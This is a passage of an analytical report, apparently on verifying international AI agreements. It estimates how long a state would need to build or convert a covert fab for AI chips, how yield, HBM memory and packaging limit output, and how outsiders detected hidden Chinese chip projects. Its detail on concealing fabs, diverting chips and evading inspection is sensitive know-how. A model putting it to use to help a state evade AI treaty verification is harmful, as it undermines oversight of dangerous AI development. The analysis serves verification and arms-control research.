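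Yield was not the main cause of delay at TSMC's Arizona fab. By October 2024, before volume production had properly started, yields there were higher than in Taiwan, according to Fortune. TSMC had copied a process that its Taiwanese fabs had used for years, so its engineers already knew how to fix most of the faults. A state with a working advanced fab could gain the same advantage in a second one.

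Even so, AI chips took longer. Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Arizona wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, 52 months after June 2021. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles as fabs and packaging* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was profitable but still ramping up in July 2026.

TSMC expects its second Arizona fab to go from tool installation to volume production much faster than its first. It originally aimed for production in 2026, postponed it to 2027 or 2028, and then brought the date forward as demand for AI chips grew. In December 2025 TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) said installation would start between July and September 2026. On 15 October Wei said installation was in progress and volume production would begin in the third quarter of 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠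 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. If TSMC keeps to this schedule, volume production will begin 9 to 15 months after the first tools are installed, compared with 22 to 25 months at the first fab.

Construction has not sped up in the same way. TSMC began building its third Arizona fab in April 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* gave a tentative estimate of about two years. According to Chen, the company now plans to move in tools in September 2027, 29 months after construction began. The first fab took 18 months to reach the same stage.

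TSMC's plans for Texas are slower still. *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an application in which construction would start in 2027, commercial operation in 2031 and full operation in 2032. TSMC would buy most of the tools in 2030. It has not committed to the project, and a company applying for a tax break has little reason to promise early dates, but four years to first output and five to full output are within Wei's range.

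### Rapidus in Japan

Rapidus has a harder task because it started in 2022 with no fab and no process of its own, and it aims to make 2 nm chips, which are at or near the current leading edge. The Government of Japan (2024) set out a plan for a pilot line in April 2025 and mass production in 2027.

The early stages went to plan. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023, finished its cleanroom in 2024, and started the pilot line in April 2025, 19 months after groundbreaking. On 10 July 2025 it confirmed that its first transistors behaved as expected. Its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not say how many working chips the company had made, according to Bloomberg Government's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025). Rapidus took 22 months to go from groundbreaking to a 2 nm prototype, which matches VerWey's average time to production for all kinds of fab.

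Rapidus took longer than expected to turn transistors into circuits. It missed its summer 2026 target for showing working SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, and was also dealing with contamination in its cleanroom, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). Chipmakers use SRAM as an early test because its simple, repeated pattern makes faults easy to find. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, and a modern processor contains hundreds of millions of these cells. By November 2026, 38 months after groundbreaking, Rapidus had not publicly shown a working SRAM cell.

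On 3 December 2026 Rapidus postponed production of some of its most advanced chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, while keeping others in the year ending March 2028. CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* reports that the company told Reuters customers had become more demanding as AI advanced. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei instead blamed technical problems. It said the postponed chips were high-performance chips for AI, and that the first standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots, would come only in small volumes, according to UDN's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*. Both explanations may be partly right, but the SRAM report makes it unlikely that customers' demands were the whole reason.

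Rapidus's new schedule allows 49 to 54 months from groundbreaking for standard chips and at least 55 for AI chips. The company then wants to increase output from about 6,000 to 25,000 wafers a month within a year. It has published no yield figures, so these dates could slip again.

Rapidus is slow for a project with so much help. IBM supplied the basic process, ASML supplied EUV machines, and the Japanese government has planned about 2.9 trillion yen of support. Its case suggests that a well-funded newcomer can build a modern fab almost as fast as TSMC, but needs much longer to make it work. Verifiers could therefore infer less from a satellite photograph of a newcomer's finished fab than from one of TSMC's.

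### SMIC in Shanghai

SMIC broke ground on a new Shanghai fab in October 2016, when it had about 16 years of experience but was well behind TSMC. It began mass production of 14 nm chips there 36 to 38 months later, in the last quarter of 2019. SMIC could still buy most foreign tools in that period, although it never received the EUV machine it had ordered. The United States restricted its access to advanced equipment in December 2020.

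SMIC then reached 7 nm without EUV. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, reported that SMIC had been shipping a 7 nm chip for bitcoin mining since July 2021, 57 months after groundbreaking. Bitcoin chips are a good first product for an immature process because they are small and consist of many copies of the same circuit. A 7 nm SMIC processor appeared in a flagship Huawei phone only in August 2023, 82 months after groundbreaking.

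Large AI chips came later still. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's AI chips, which SMIC makes, had risen to nearly 40 percent from about 20 percent a year earlier. If the chip has an area of about 6.6 cm², as analysts usually report, the yield formula D = −ln(Y)/A implies that the defect density fell from about 0.24 to 0.14 per cm² in a year. This assumes that all the failures came from random defects, which is probably wrong for a process this difficult, but it gives a rough idea of the pace. If the defect density fell by the same proportion each year, SMIC would take nearly three years to go from 0.5 to 0.1 per cm².

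The report of SMIC's 40 percent yield came 100 months after groundbreaking, more than twice the time TSMC needed to start volume production in Arizona. Some of the difference was by choice, since SMIC spent its first three years on 14 nm. SMIC eventually made AI chips in volume without EUV, so lacking the best foreign tools delays a determined company but does not necessarily stop it.

### Projects that stalled or collapsed

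Intel's 10 nm process is the best-known case of an experienced chipmaker falling years behind schedule. Intel had its own fabs, plenty of money and decades of practice. It expected to ship 10 nm chips around 2016, but shipped a token number in 2018 and reached volume only in 2019. It had tried to shrink its circuits by an unusually large step without EUV, which meant printing some layers in several passes. Each pass increased the risk that defects or misalignment would ruin the chip.

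Construction did not cause the delay of about three years. SMIC used a similar method of repeated printing for its 7 nm chips, and a covert fab without EUV would have to do the same. A state could therefore finish such a fab on time and still need years more to reach useful yield. GlobalFoundries, another large American chipmaker, gave up on 7 nm in 2018 because it decided the process would cost too much.

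Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) failed much earlier. Its founders set it up in Wuhan, China, in 2017 and promised to make 14 nm and then 7 nm chips, with a planned investment of about 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion). They had no record in chipmaking, but they hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive. An ASML lithography machine arrived in December 2019, and HSMC soon used it as security for a bank loan. In 2020 the local government warned that the project was short of money and later took it over. HSMC had not produced any chips when it told its remaining staff to leave in early 2021.

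HSMC is weaker evidence than Intel about a covert state project, because a government that wanted AI chips badly enough would not let its fab run out of money. HSMC still shows that hiring one respected executive and buying one advanced machine are not enough to reach useful yield. A state that kept its project secret would also find it harder to recruit experienced engineers.

Some long delays are deliberate. Intel broke ground on Fab 62 in Arizona in September 2021 and finished the shell, but started installing production tools only in October 2026. It expects the fab to be operational by the end of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. That is up to 87 months after groundbreaking, but most of that time passed before any production tools arrived, so the total is a poor measure of how long Intel's engineers need to get a fab running.

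Leaving out failed projects makes fabs look faster to build. If a quarter of all projects never reach volume, the median time for all projects is the time by which two-thirds of the successful ones have reached it (0.5/0.75). The record of enrichment plants is biased in the same direction, so build times and detection delays are both probably longer than the known cases suggest. These errors cancel in a comparison only if they are the same size.

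### How much time conversion saves

A state could also convert an existing fab. How much time this saves depends on what it can reuse. In an old fab, that may be little more than the building. TSMC is closing a 6-inch wafer fab and an 8-inch wafer fab and will use the space for advanced chips, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Advanced fabs use 12-inch wafers, so the old production tools are of little use in them.

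A newer fab can keep many of its tools when it converts to a more advanced process. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment in Tainan to make 3 nm chips. It described this work in January 2026 and was still doing it in October, but it has not said how long it takes to convert a line. TSMC already makes 3 nm chips in the same city, so its engineers can transfer a process they know from a nearby site.

TSMC began installing tools in Arizona 18 months after starting construction, and Rapidus received its EUV machine 15 months after starting construction. Using a ready cleanroom should therefore save about 15 to 18 months, or up to two years where construction is slower. A converted fab that needed all new tools would still face the delays below.

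| Fab | First tools | Volume production | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | July–October 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 9–15 |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | December 2022 | Last quarter of 2024 | 22–25 |
| Intel Fab 62 | October 2026 | By the end of 2028 (planned start of operations) | Up to 26 |
| Rapidus, standard chips | December 2024 (EUV) | October 2027–March 2028 (planned) | 34–39 |

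Keeping the tools should save several more months. It should also help with yield, because the staff already know how each machine behaves. SMIC's Shanghai fab is a rough guide to conversion without EUV. It went from mass production at 14 nm to its first 7 nm shipments in 18 to 21 months, using many of the same kinds of tools. That may understate the work, since SMIC could have begun developing the 7 nm process before 2019, and its first 7 nm chips were small. It took more than five years from the start of 14 nm production for Huawei's AI chips to reach a yield of nearly 40 percent.

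Conversion therefore saves the most time when the engineers already have a working process to copy. If they have to develop a new one, they skip construction but still face the stage that held up Intel and Rapidus. The state also loses the chips the converted fab was making.

### Ranges for three starting points

The estimates below measure the time from groundbreaking, or the start of conversion work, until a fab makes large AI chips in volume at a yield of about 40 percent. They are judgements based on a small number of cases, several of which are company plans rather than results.

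For an experienced team on a new site with full access to foreign tools, the shortest plausible time is about 30 to 32 months, made up of 18 to 20 months of construction and a fast ramp of about a year. The longest plausible time comes from Wei's upper figure and the Texas application. TSMC's first Arizona fab falls between the two. It reached volume production after 40 to 43 months and produced its first wafer of Nvidia AI chips after 52.

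No company has built a fab for AI chips without foreign tools or support, so there is no direct evidence of how long that would take. Rapidus expects to need at least 55 months with generous foreign help. SMIC's fab took 100 months to reach the reported yield, and SMIC had bought many foreign tools before the restrictions tightened. A state that had to rely on its own toolmakers would probably need seven years, even if those toolmakers already had suitable machines.

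If the toolmakers had to invent those machines first, it could take far longer. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology in volume only in 2018 and 2019. China is now trying to develop its own EUV machines. A state could do this work before breaking ground, in which case most of the delay would not count toward the fab's build time.

| Starting point | Months to volume production of AI chips at useful yield |
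|---|---|
| New site, experienced team with foreign tools | 30–60, most likely about 45 |
| New site, no foreign tools or support | 84 or more, with no firm upper limit and a real chance of failure |
| Conversion of an advanced fab, using a process the team already runs elsewhere | 12–30 |
| Conversion of an advanced fab, with a process the team must still develop | 24–60 |

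## How much output would matter

A fab that has reached volume production still has to make enough chips to matter. The working figure of 100,000 H100-equivalents is one possible standard for how many is enough. For enrichment plants, the standard is one significant quantity, and analysts argue mainly about how fast a plant could produce that much.

### One bomb's worth of uranium from a plant like Fordow

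Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges for Fordow, so that is a realistic size for an enrichment plant meant to be secret. Iran Watch estimates that they need about 32,000 square feet of floor space, roughly the area of two professional hockey rinks.

Published estimates of how long such a plant would take to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb range from six months to four years. Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka of the Federation of American Scientists estimated four years, assuming the plant started with natural uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article* objected that they had not explained their figure. Barzashka's technical brief, *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, based it on the output the same type of centrifuge was then achieving at Natanz. The Institute estimated up to twice that output, which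 would cut the time to as little as two years.

Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) also estimated two years, based on the production rate at the time. The American government projected one or two bombs a year. To make two a year, Iran would have had to quadruple the output of its machines, which Iran Watch considered possible in theory.

These estimates differ mostly in the centrifuge performance they assume. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, so a plant that needs four years delivers 1,350 SWU a year, and one that needs six months delivers 10,800. The table shows how Fordow's lead time depends on the estimate used, assuming the plant had started enriching at full capacity in January 2010, a year after the United States identified its purpose.

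| Estimate for 3,000 centrifuges | Time for one bomb | Lead time from identified purpose (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists, from natural uranium | 4 years | 60 |
| Iran Watch, at the 2009 production rate | 2 years | 36 |
| Federation of American Scientists, from low-enriched uranium | 1 year | 24 |
| American projection, one bomb a year | 1 year | 24 |
| American projection, two bombs a year | 6 months | 18 |

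An existing stock of enriched uranium shortens the time. Starting with low-enriched uranium cuts the Federation's estimate from four years to one, which matches the standard formula. Uranium enriched to 20 percent is about 90 percent of the way to weapon-grade, according to the Wisconsin Project, so the same plant would need about five months. With uranium at 60 percent it would need weeks, though taking any of this material from a declared plant could alert inspectors.

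Better centrifuges also shorten the time. The Wisconsin Project estimates that 3,000 of Iran's newer IR-2m centrifuges, at nominal capacity, could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in 3.2 months. They also need about a fifth of the space that older ones need for the same output. If Iran had been able to fill Fordow with them by January 2010, the lead time would have been 15 months.

The standard could also be more than one bomb. Iran Watch assumed that a new nuclear power would want at least five. At the 2009 rate, 3,000 centrifuges would have taken ten years to enrich enough uranium for five bombs, and Fordow's lead time would have been 11 years. Verifiers generally use one bomb because a state with a single weapon is already much harder to coerce or attack.

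### From wafers to computing power

A covert fab that processed 5,000 wafers a month would have about a ninth of the capacity SMIC had at the end of 2025 for chips at 7 nm and below. That would be large for a secret plant but not for an AI chip programme. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei has had SMIC make tens of thousands of wafers of the main chip for its AI processors.

Each wafer has room for about 62 chips the size of an H100's main chip, so the fab makes 3.72 million a year, including defective ones. At 0.1 defects per cm², the simple yield formula gives a yield of 44 percent, or about 1.6 million working chips. At 0.5 defects per cm², the yield is 1.7 percent, or about 63,000 working chips. The building, machines, power and wafers are the same in both cases, so an outside observer who knew all of those would still be uncertain about the fab's output by a factor of 26.

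A fab without the newest tools would make slower chips than the H100. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100 about 15,800 on a standard scale of processing performance. It sets its minimum for an AI chip at 4,000, just below Nvidia's earlier A100, which TSMC made at 7 nm. On that scale, an A100 scores slightly more than a quarter of what an H100 does. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two large 7 nm chips, each with about 30 percent of the performance of an H100.

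At 30 percent, the covert fab makes about 490,000 H100-equivalents a year (about 41,000 a month) at the higher yield and 19,000 a year (about 1,600 a month) at the lower one.

The conversion is approximate even if the yield is known. Epoch AI converts chips using their maximum speed for 8-bit calculations, which leaves out differences in memory and software. It considers the results most accurate for training, where calculation speed is usually the main limit. An older chip may therefore perform below its rating when running a finished model for users.

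### Memory and packaging

Before the fab's good chips can be used as AI processors, a packaging plant has to join each one to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with very fine connections. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that it can fetch data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM at scale, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable volume or yield.

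The scarcest of these inputs limits the number of finished processors:

finished processors = packaging yield × the smallest of (good chips, memory stacks ÷ stacks per processor, packaging capacity)

In this formula, every capacity covers the same period, and each processor uses one large chip. If each processor also needs four memory stacks, the fab uses about 546,000 stacks a month at a yield of 44 percent. A state that had stockpiled a million stacks before the agreement would run out in less than two months. By then it could have finished 250,000 processors, worth 75,000 H100-equivalents, still short of 100,000. If packaging ruined one in five processors, the state would have 60,000 H100-equivalents.

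At a yield of 1.7 percent, the same stockpile would last nearly four years. Memory therefore limits a high-yield fab much more than a low-yield one. A state that raised its yield from 1.7 to 44 percent would get the full benefit only if it could also obtain 26 times as much memory every month.

The state could make its own HBM, but that would require another advanced production line with its own ramp-up. It could also design processors around ordinary memory. Their rating in H100-equivalents might hardly change, because it depends on calculation speed, but they would spend more time waiting for data.

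The notes to a draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recommend monitoring high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production, packaging, testing and server assembly as well as the fabs. They also point out that current AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips because they have large amounts of HBM. If inspectors controlled the world's HBM, a covert fab would need a covert memory plant too, and meaningful output could not begin until both were ready.

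### Competing standards for chips

Proposals for AI agreements differ widely in how much computing power a state could use without permission. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, starts monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten list two looser proposals. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) requires a license at 10^17 operations per second and prohibits anything above 10^19. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) sets both limits ten times higher. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, so the two prohibitions begin at roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

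Other standards come from what a covert project might achieve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in 2026 called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips under joint inspection. In one branch, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

A state's share of the world's computing power is another possible measure. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI figure of 20 million, the latest available, which is probably the same total that Koopmanschap and Barten describe as 20.2 million chips.

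The table applies each standard to the covert fab, assuming enough memory and perfect packaging. The last column assumes volume production 45 months after groundbreaking, the most likely figure for an experienced team with foreign tools, and ignores any chips made during the ramp. The 1.7 percent column assumes yield never improves. This is unlikely in a fab that keeps operating, but it shows what happens if engineers can't fix the process.

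| Standard | H100-equivalents | Production time at 44% yield | Production time at 1.7% yield | Months from groundbreaking at 44% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI monitoring limit | 16 | 2 wafers | 51 wafers | Under 45, during the ramp |
| Prohibition in *A Narrow Path* | 10,000 | 1 week | 6 months | 45 |
| Prohibition in *Keep the Future Human* | 100,000 | 2 months | 5 years | 47 |
| 1 percent of the world total | 200,000 | 5 months | 11 years | 50 |
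| Covert project in Plan A | 500,000 | 12 months | 26 years | 57 |
| The whole world total | 20 million | 41 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 500 |

For a fab with good yield, raising the standard from 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents delays the date when the fab would matter by only a year, from 45 to 57 months, because construction and the ramp take up most of that time. For a fab with terrible yield, the same change adds more than 25 years. Verifiers who expect a competent violator can therefore tolerate some disagreement about the standard, but those who expect an incompetent one cannot say even roughly when its fab would matter.

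A fab could pass the 16-H100 limit with its first few dozen wafers, perhaps two years or less after groundbreaking, if any large chips worked. If that counted as meaningful output, verifiers would have to find the fab before it had made many chips.

The limit makes more sense as a trigger for monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also proposes limits on total training computation, measured in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). States would need approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and could not carry out any above 10^24. At half its maximum speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. Monitoring therefore starts at a cluster size that could reach the lower limit within weeks but could not reach the upper one in a reasonable time.

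One month's output from a covert fab could be enough for a forbidden training run. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours if the fab's yield were 44 percent, or in about 15 days if it were 1.7 percent. But breaking the rule would not necessarily give the state a dangerous system. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that is already public, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI researchers say nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they chose a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous.

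### Why the standard moves

A standard based on the world total rises as other countries buy chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued for three years from 20 million H100-equivalents, the total would reach about 720 million. Plan A assumes slower growth, to about 200 million at the start of 2029.

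The covert fab would need 49 months at its higher yield to make two million, which is 1 percent of 200 million. It would reach 1 percent of the world total 94 months after groundbreaking, compared with 50 months if that total had stayed at 20 million. If the world total kept growing at a similar pace while the fab's output stayed constant, the fab might never reach 1 percent.

An impressive amount of computing power can quickly become ordinary. OpenAI's computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At 44 percent yield, a year's output from the covert fab would have exceeded OpenAI's total at the end of 2024 but would have been less than a third of its total a year later.

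Better algorithms, however, would reduce the number of chips a violator needs. If the violator's AI system requires 500,000 H100-equivalents when construction begins, and that requirement halves every year, it will have fallen to about 37,000 when the fab reaches volume production 45 months later. A fab with a yield of 44 percent would make that many in less than a month. Even with a yield of 1.7 percent, a fab would meet the requirement in about a year, because the requirement keeps falling during production. It would take 26 years if the requirement stayed at 500,000.

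The yearly halving is only an assumption, but it shows why restrictions on research matter to the fab question. The MIRI draft would restrict research into more efficient algorithms, which should slow the fall if states obey. Plan A would share most research openly, so a covert project could use much of what legal projects discovered. In both cases, the violator might also make secret advances of its own.

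An agreement can also make a given number of chips matter more by holding back everyone else. In Plan A, inspected data centres keep growing, and a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents has about 0.25% of the world total. Its rivals could probably use their much larger supply to build defences. If all other countries stopped large training runs, as under the MIRI draft, the same project could run the most advanced training in the world.

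A complete ban on making AI chips, which the notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mention as a fallback if monitoring fails, would help a covert fab even more. According to the notes, AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. If a quarter of the world's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 20 million H100-equivalents would shrink to about 1.1 million in ten years. A covert fab that broke ground when the ban began and kept a yield of 44 percent would have about 1.4 million working by then, after losing chips at the same rate. Chips in inspected data centres might last longer, especially if inspectors kept some switched off, but the violator's share would still grow every year.

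### Chips hidden before the agreement

A state could have uncounted chips without building a fab if it hid some of the chips it already owned before the agreement began. This stock would be like the enriched uranium that lets a secret plant start with most of the enrichment already done, except that the chips would be ready to use immediately.

The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and manages the diversion well, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, verifiers would find the rest because most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the customer records of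 companies such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead to nearly all the others. It puts the traceable share at 98.5 percent.

Open research has not come close to that. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the chips whose owners Epoch AI could not name, which would leave about a million chips, or 5 percent of the world total, unaccounted for. Governments with access to sales records, informants and intercepted messages should do better, but the AI Futures range depends on how much better they do.

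Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Verifiers could start with those companies' records and focus the search on the remaining 29 percent, equivalent to about 6 million H100 chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export rules. Its median is 660,000, of which court cases and press investigations document nearly 300,000. These figures don't show how many chips could escape an inspection, because a chip hidden from American customs officers may sit openly in a Chinese data centre, where an inspector could count it.

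A state could also build up its supply of chips legally before an agreement. In January 2026 the United States began allowing case-by-case exports to China of chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips. These would be harder to hide than smuggled chips because the seller would have records of them, but they would still give a government more chips to divert.

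The next table compares these amounts with the covert fab's output at 44 percent yield. The production times exclude the 45 months needed to build the fab and bring it to volume production.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Equivalent fab production |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of 20 million | 20,000 | 2 weeks |
| 1.4 percent of 20 million | 280,000 | 7 months |
| 0.1 percent of Plan A's 200 million | 200,000 | 5 months |
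| 1.4 percent of Plan A's 200 million | 2.8 million | 68 months |
| Epoch AI's median for smuggling to China | 660,000 | 16 months |
| Possible legal sales under the 2026 rule | About 1 million | 24 months |

Hiding existing chips would be much faster than building a secret fab. A state that diverted 280,000 H100-equivalents could begin training on the day the agreement took effect, while a state that broke ground on a fab that day would wait more than four years for the same amount. Diversion would also avoid the risk of failed yield and the need for secret supplies of HBM. If the relevant threshold were 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state that had already diverted that many would gain little from a fab.

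The fab becomes more useful if the standard is high or the agreement lasts a long time. Once new supplies stop, a hidden stockpile can only shrink, but a fab can replace failed chips and add more. If a quarter were lost each year, a stockpile of 280,000 H100-equivalents would fall to about 95,000 by the time the fab reached volume production and to 16,000 after ten years. The notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recommend tighter controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips because a factory can supply chips for many years, even after its owner has left the treaty.

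A state could also hide chips and build a secret fab. If all 280,000 hidden H100-equivalents still worked when the fab was ready, the fab would need to make only 220,000 more to reach 500,000, which would take about five months instead of twelve. If a quarter of the chips still working failed each year, the hidden chips would save only about two months. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a violator with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A fab that began operating within that decade could replace the chips that wore out and shorten that time.

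## What recent Chinese chip projects show about detection

Chinese chipmakers have had a reason to keep some of their work secret since 2019, when the United States blacklisted Huawei and barred American companies from dealing with it without a licence. Outsiders have since found fabs hidden behind front companies and an advanced manufacturing process used to make a bitcoin-mining chip. These projects did not break an AI agreement, but they are the closest evidence of how quickly outsiders notice chip capacity that its owner does not advertise.

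For most of the projects, outsiders don't know whether or when output reached 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the lead times below run to first output (the first chips a project made or planned to make) unless the text gives another end point. Lead times to meaningful output would be longer. Where a source gives only a year, the calculations again use 1 July.

### Fabs linked to Huawei

News reports described a Huawei chip plant before it existed. In November 2020, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported on a planned production line that would start with 45 nm chips, a technology then 15 years old, and reach 20 nm by late 2022. Its sources were engineers and executives familiar with the project.

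The fab with the best-documented dates belongs to Pengxinwei IC Manufacturing Company (PXW), which a former Huawei executive set up in Shenzhen in June 2021. In October 2022 Bloomberg published evidence that construction had begun more than seven months earlier. Five American senators then complained in a letter to President Biden that his administration had done nothing about the fab "despite being aware of the project for some time" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Colleagues Call On President Biden To Oppose Huawei-Aligned Semiconductor Plant*, 2022). If they were right, the government found the fab less than seven months after construction began.

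PXW expected its machines in 2023 and its first 28 nm chips in 2025, according to Asia Times (2022). Bloomberg's report therefore came about 33 months before planned production. The United States acted within that time and had blacklisted PXW by August 2023.

The purpose of PXW's fab remained unclear after it was found. The senators expected it to make chips as advanced as 7 nm, nearly all for Huawei. In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned its members that Huawei had bought at least two chip plants and was building at least three more, according to TechNode (2023). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, covering the same warning, lists PXW as a maker of image sensors and radio chips and concludes that the whole network could not produce advanced processors. By February 2026 PXW had become a key research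 base for Huawei with pilot production lines, according to a Nikkei report relayed by TrendForce.

These descriptions span 40 months and do not fit together well. PXW may have changed its plans after the blacklisting, or some of the reports may have been wrong. Neither possibility would reassure a verifier, because a fab that outsiders correctly judge harmless one year can install different tools the next.

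SwaySure, a memory company founded in Shenzhen in March 2022, changed in a similar way. The trade group listed it as a maker of memory for cars, consumer electronics and wearables. In July 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) reported that Huawei was working with SwaySure and the Chinese government on a larger memory plant. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) presents the move as an attempt to secure high-bandwidth memory for Huawei's AI chips. If so, a plant that looked irrelevant to AI in 2023 could supply one of the scarcest parts of an AI processor.

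The trade group suggested that Huawei was evading sanctions by buying and building fabs under other companies' names. DIGITIMES reported that by May 2025 South Korean media were attributing seven companies and 11 fabs to Huawei. Huawei denies that such a network exists. The buildings were in plain view, and Huawei allegedly hid only its connection to them. This kind of concealment would be much less useful under an AI agreement that required states to declare every fab, regardless of which company owned it.

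Also in May 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei was behind three sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, including a production line for advanced chips. The report came about 34 months after construction began in 2022. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* credits the discovery to satellites in its title, but its summary also mentions people familiar with the matter and reporters' visits to the area. The images showed three factories in the same distinctive style going up quickly. Satellite images cannot show who controls a factory or how small its transistors are, so the claims about Huawei and advanced chips must have come mostly from the people familiar with the matter.

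Even the start of production at Guanlan is uncertain. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reported in May 2025 that Huawei's own plant there was already operating. Three months later the Financial Times reported that Huawei aimed to start production at a plant for AI chips by the end of the year, with two more to follow in 2026. Huawei replied that it had no plans for plants of its own, according to The Standard's *China aims to triple AI chip output reducing Nvidias dependency FT says*. It is unclear whether the AI chip plant was one of the Guanlan buildings. If it was, the May report would have come up to eight months before production started, but if heise online was right that the plant was already operating, the report gave no lead time.

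### A new process in an old fab

A converted fab shows even fewer signs that satellites can detect. Huali Microelectronics, a Shanghai chipmaker, began research on 7 nm chips in 2025 inside an existing plant, Hua Hong Fab 6. The public learned of it in March 2026 from a Reuters report that cited unnamed sources, reprinted in Dawn as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*. If work began in mid-2025, it went unreported for about eight months. Huali planned to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, about nine months after the report.

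This is one of the few cases where we also know how long outsiders took to respond. According to DIGITIMES, the US Department of Commerce had sent letters about Hua Hong's 7 nm work to several large makers of chip equipment by 21 May 2026, about two months after the work was reported. If the letters were an adequate response, that left seven months of usable warning.

The American letters may not have come in time. They do not bind Chinese toolmakers, and Huali was getting help from some of these, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier. A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warns that the fab may already have every tool it needs by the time the United States and its allies agree to restrict it. At good yield, a few thousand wafers a month would also be enough to matter.

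### The 7 nm chip in a bitcoin miner

SMIC did not hide its fabs, and it revealed some of its ambitions. In mid-2020 it told analysts that much of its 14 nm equipment could make more advanced chips. Specialists also knew that a customer had finished a design for SMIC's next process. According to Clarke's *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, informed people in the industry had fully expected such chips when proof of them came in 2022.

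The proof came from a commercial product. MinerVa, a Chinese company that sells bitcoin-mining machines, listed a 7 nm chip on its website in September 2021. It said mass production had started that July but did not name the manufacturer. TechInsights bought one, took it apart and published its finding on 19 July 2022. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Top Chipmaker Makes Big Tech Advances Despite US Curbs* (2022), a person familiar with the work confirmed the result.

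Outsiders thus knew that SMIC was working on something beyond 14 nm about 12 months before it made the first chips. About 12 months after production began, they could show that it had succeeded. The evidence had been on a public website for ten of those months. The American government had a strong reason to watch, because it had been trying since late 2020 to deny SMIC equipment for chips of 10 nm and below.

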